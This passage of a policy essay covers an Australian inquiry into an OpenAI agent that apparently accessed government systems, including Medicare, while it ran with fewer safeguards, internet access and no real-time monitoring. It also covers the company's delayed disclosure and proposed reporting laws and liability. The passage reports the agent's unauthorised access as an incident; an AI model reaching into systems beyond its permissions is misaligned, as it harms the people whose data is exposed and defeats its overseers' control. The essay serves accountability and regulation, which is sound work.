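On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Kwon also said the breach itself should not have happened. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of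 the facts.

People at OpenAI had decided to run an agent with fewer safeguards and an internet connection, and without monitoring that would have caught the access at the time. Those decisions make Matthias's argument harder to apply, even though OpenAI called the access unintentional and nothing published suggests that anyone there told the agent to break in. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for unintended internet use, and that this had let it report another incident within 48 hours. If the company could have done this in June, it had a reasonable way to limit the harm without predicting exactly what the agent would do. The four-week delay between documenting the incident and reporting it had nothing to do with learned behaviour.

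The case also shows how limited human supervision can be. OpenAI was using AI models to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, which cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it.

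OpenAI answered publicly, but largely because it chose to. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged that they report such incidents at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the access broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In October, the government was still considering whether the agent's actions were illegal.

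On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents and would create a regulator able to impose significant penalties. Companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, much as Danish air traffic controllers do.

The Australian government will consider a "failure to prevent" offence for AI developers, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Britain and Australia already have such offences for bribery. A company can be guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under a similar offence for AI, prosecutors would not have to show that anyone intended or predicted what an agent did. A court could instead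 examine the human decisions behind the company's precautions and judge whether those precautions were good enough.
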